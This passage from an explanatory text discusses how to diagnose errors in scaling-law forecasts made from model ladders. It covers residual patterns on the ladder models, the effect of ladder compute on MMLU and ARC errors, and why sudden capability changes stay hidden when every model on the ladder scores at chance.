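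The same test works on the models used in the fit. For example, the curve for TaskCE underestimated the performance of the shortest training runs and overestimated that of the longest. This happened for both the smallest and the largest ladder models, which is unlikely to be chance. Lourie and colleagues recommend plotting the data and checking the fit this way for every new set-up, because a trend found by one group may not hold for another.

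Changing the length of the ladder can also help diagnose forecast errors. When Bhagia and colleagues cut the ladder's compute from 3.2% to 0.1% of the 7-billion-parameter target's, the error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%, but the errors on the two ARC benchmarks fell slightly. Extending a ladder normally helps whether the error comes from noise or from a slightly wrong curve, so a forecast that gets worse with a longer ladder is worth investigating.

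These checks can only find errors that already appear within the ladder. If we leave out Bhagia and colleagues' largest models and forecast them from the smaller ones, we extend the curve by a factor of about three in compute, while their larger target was 195 times beyond the ladder. A slight bend in the curve might not show over the shorter distance. A sudden change, such as the one in the lettered format, wouldn't show at all, because every model on the ladder would still score at chance level.
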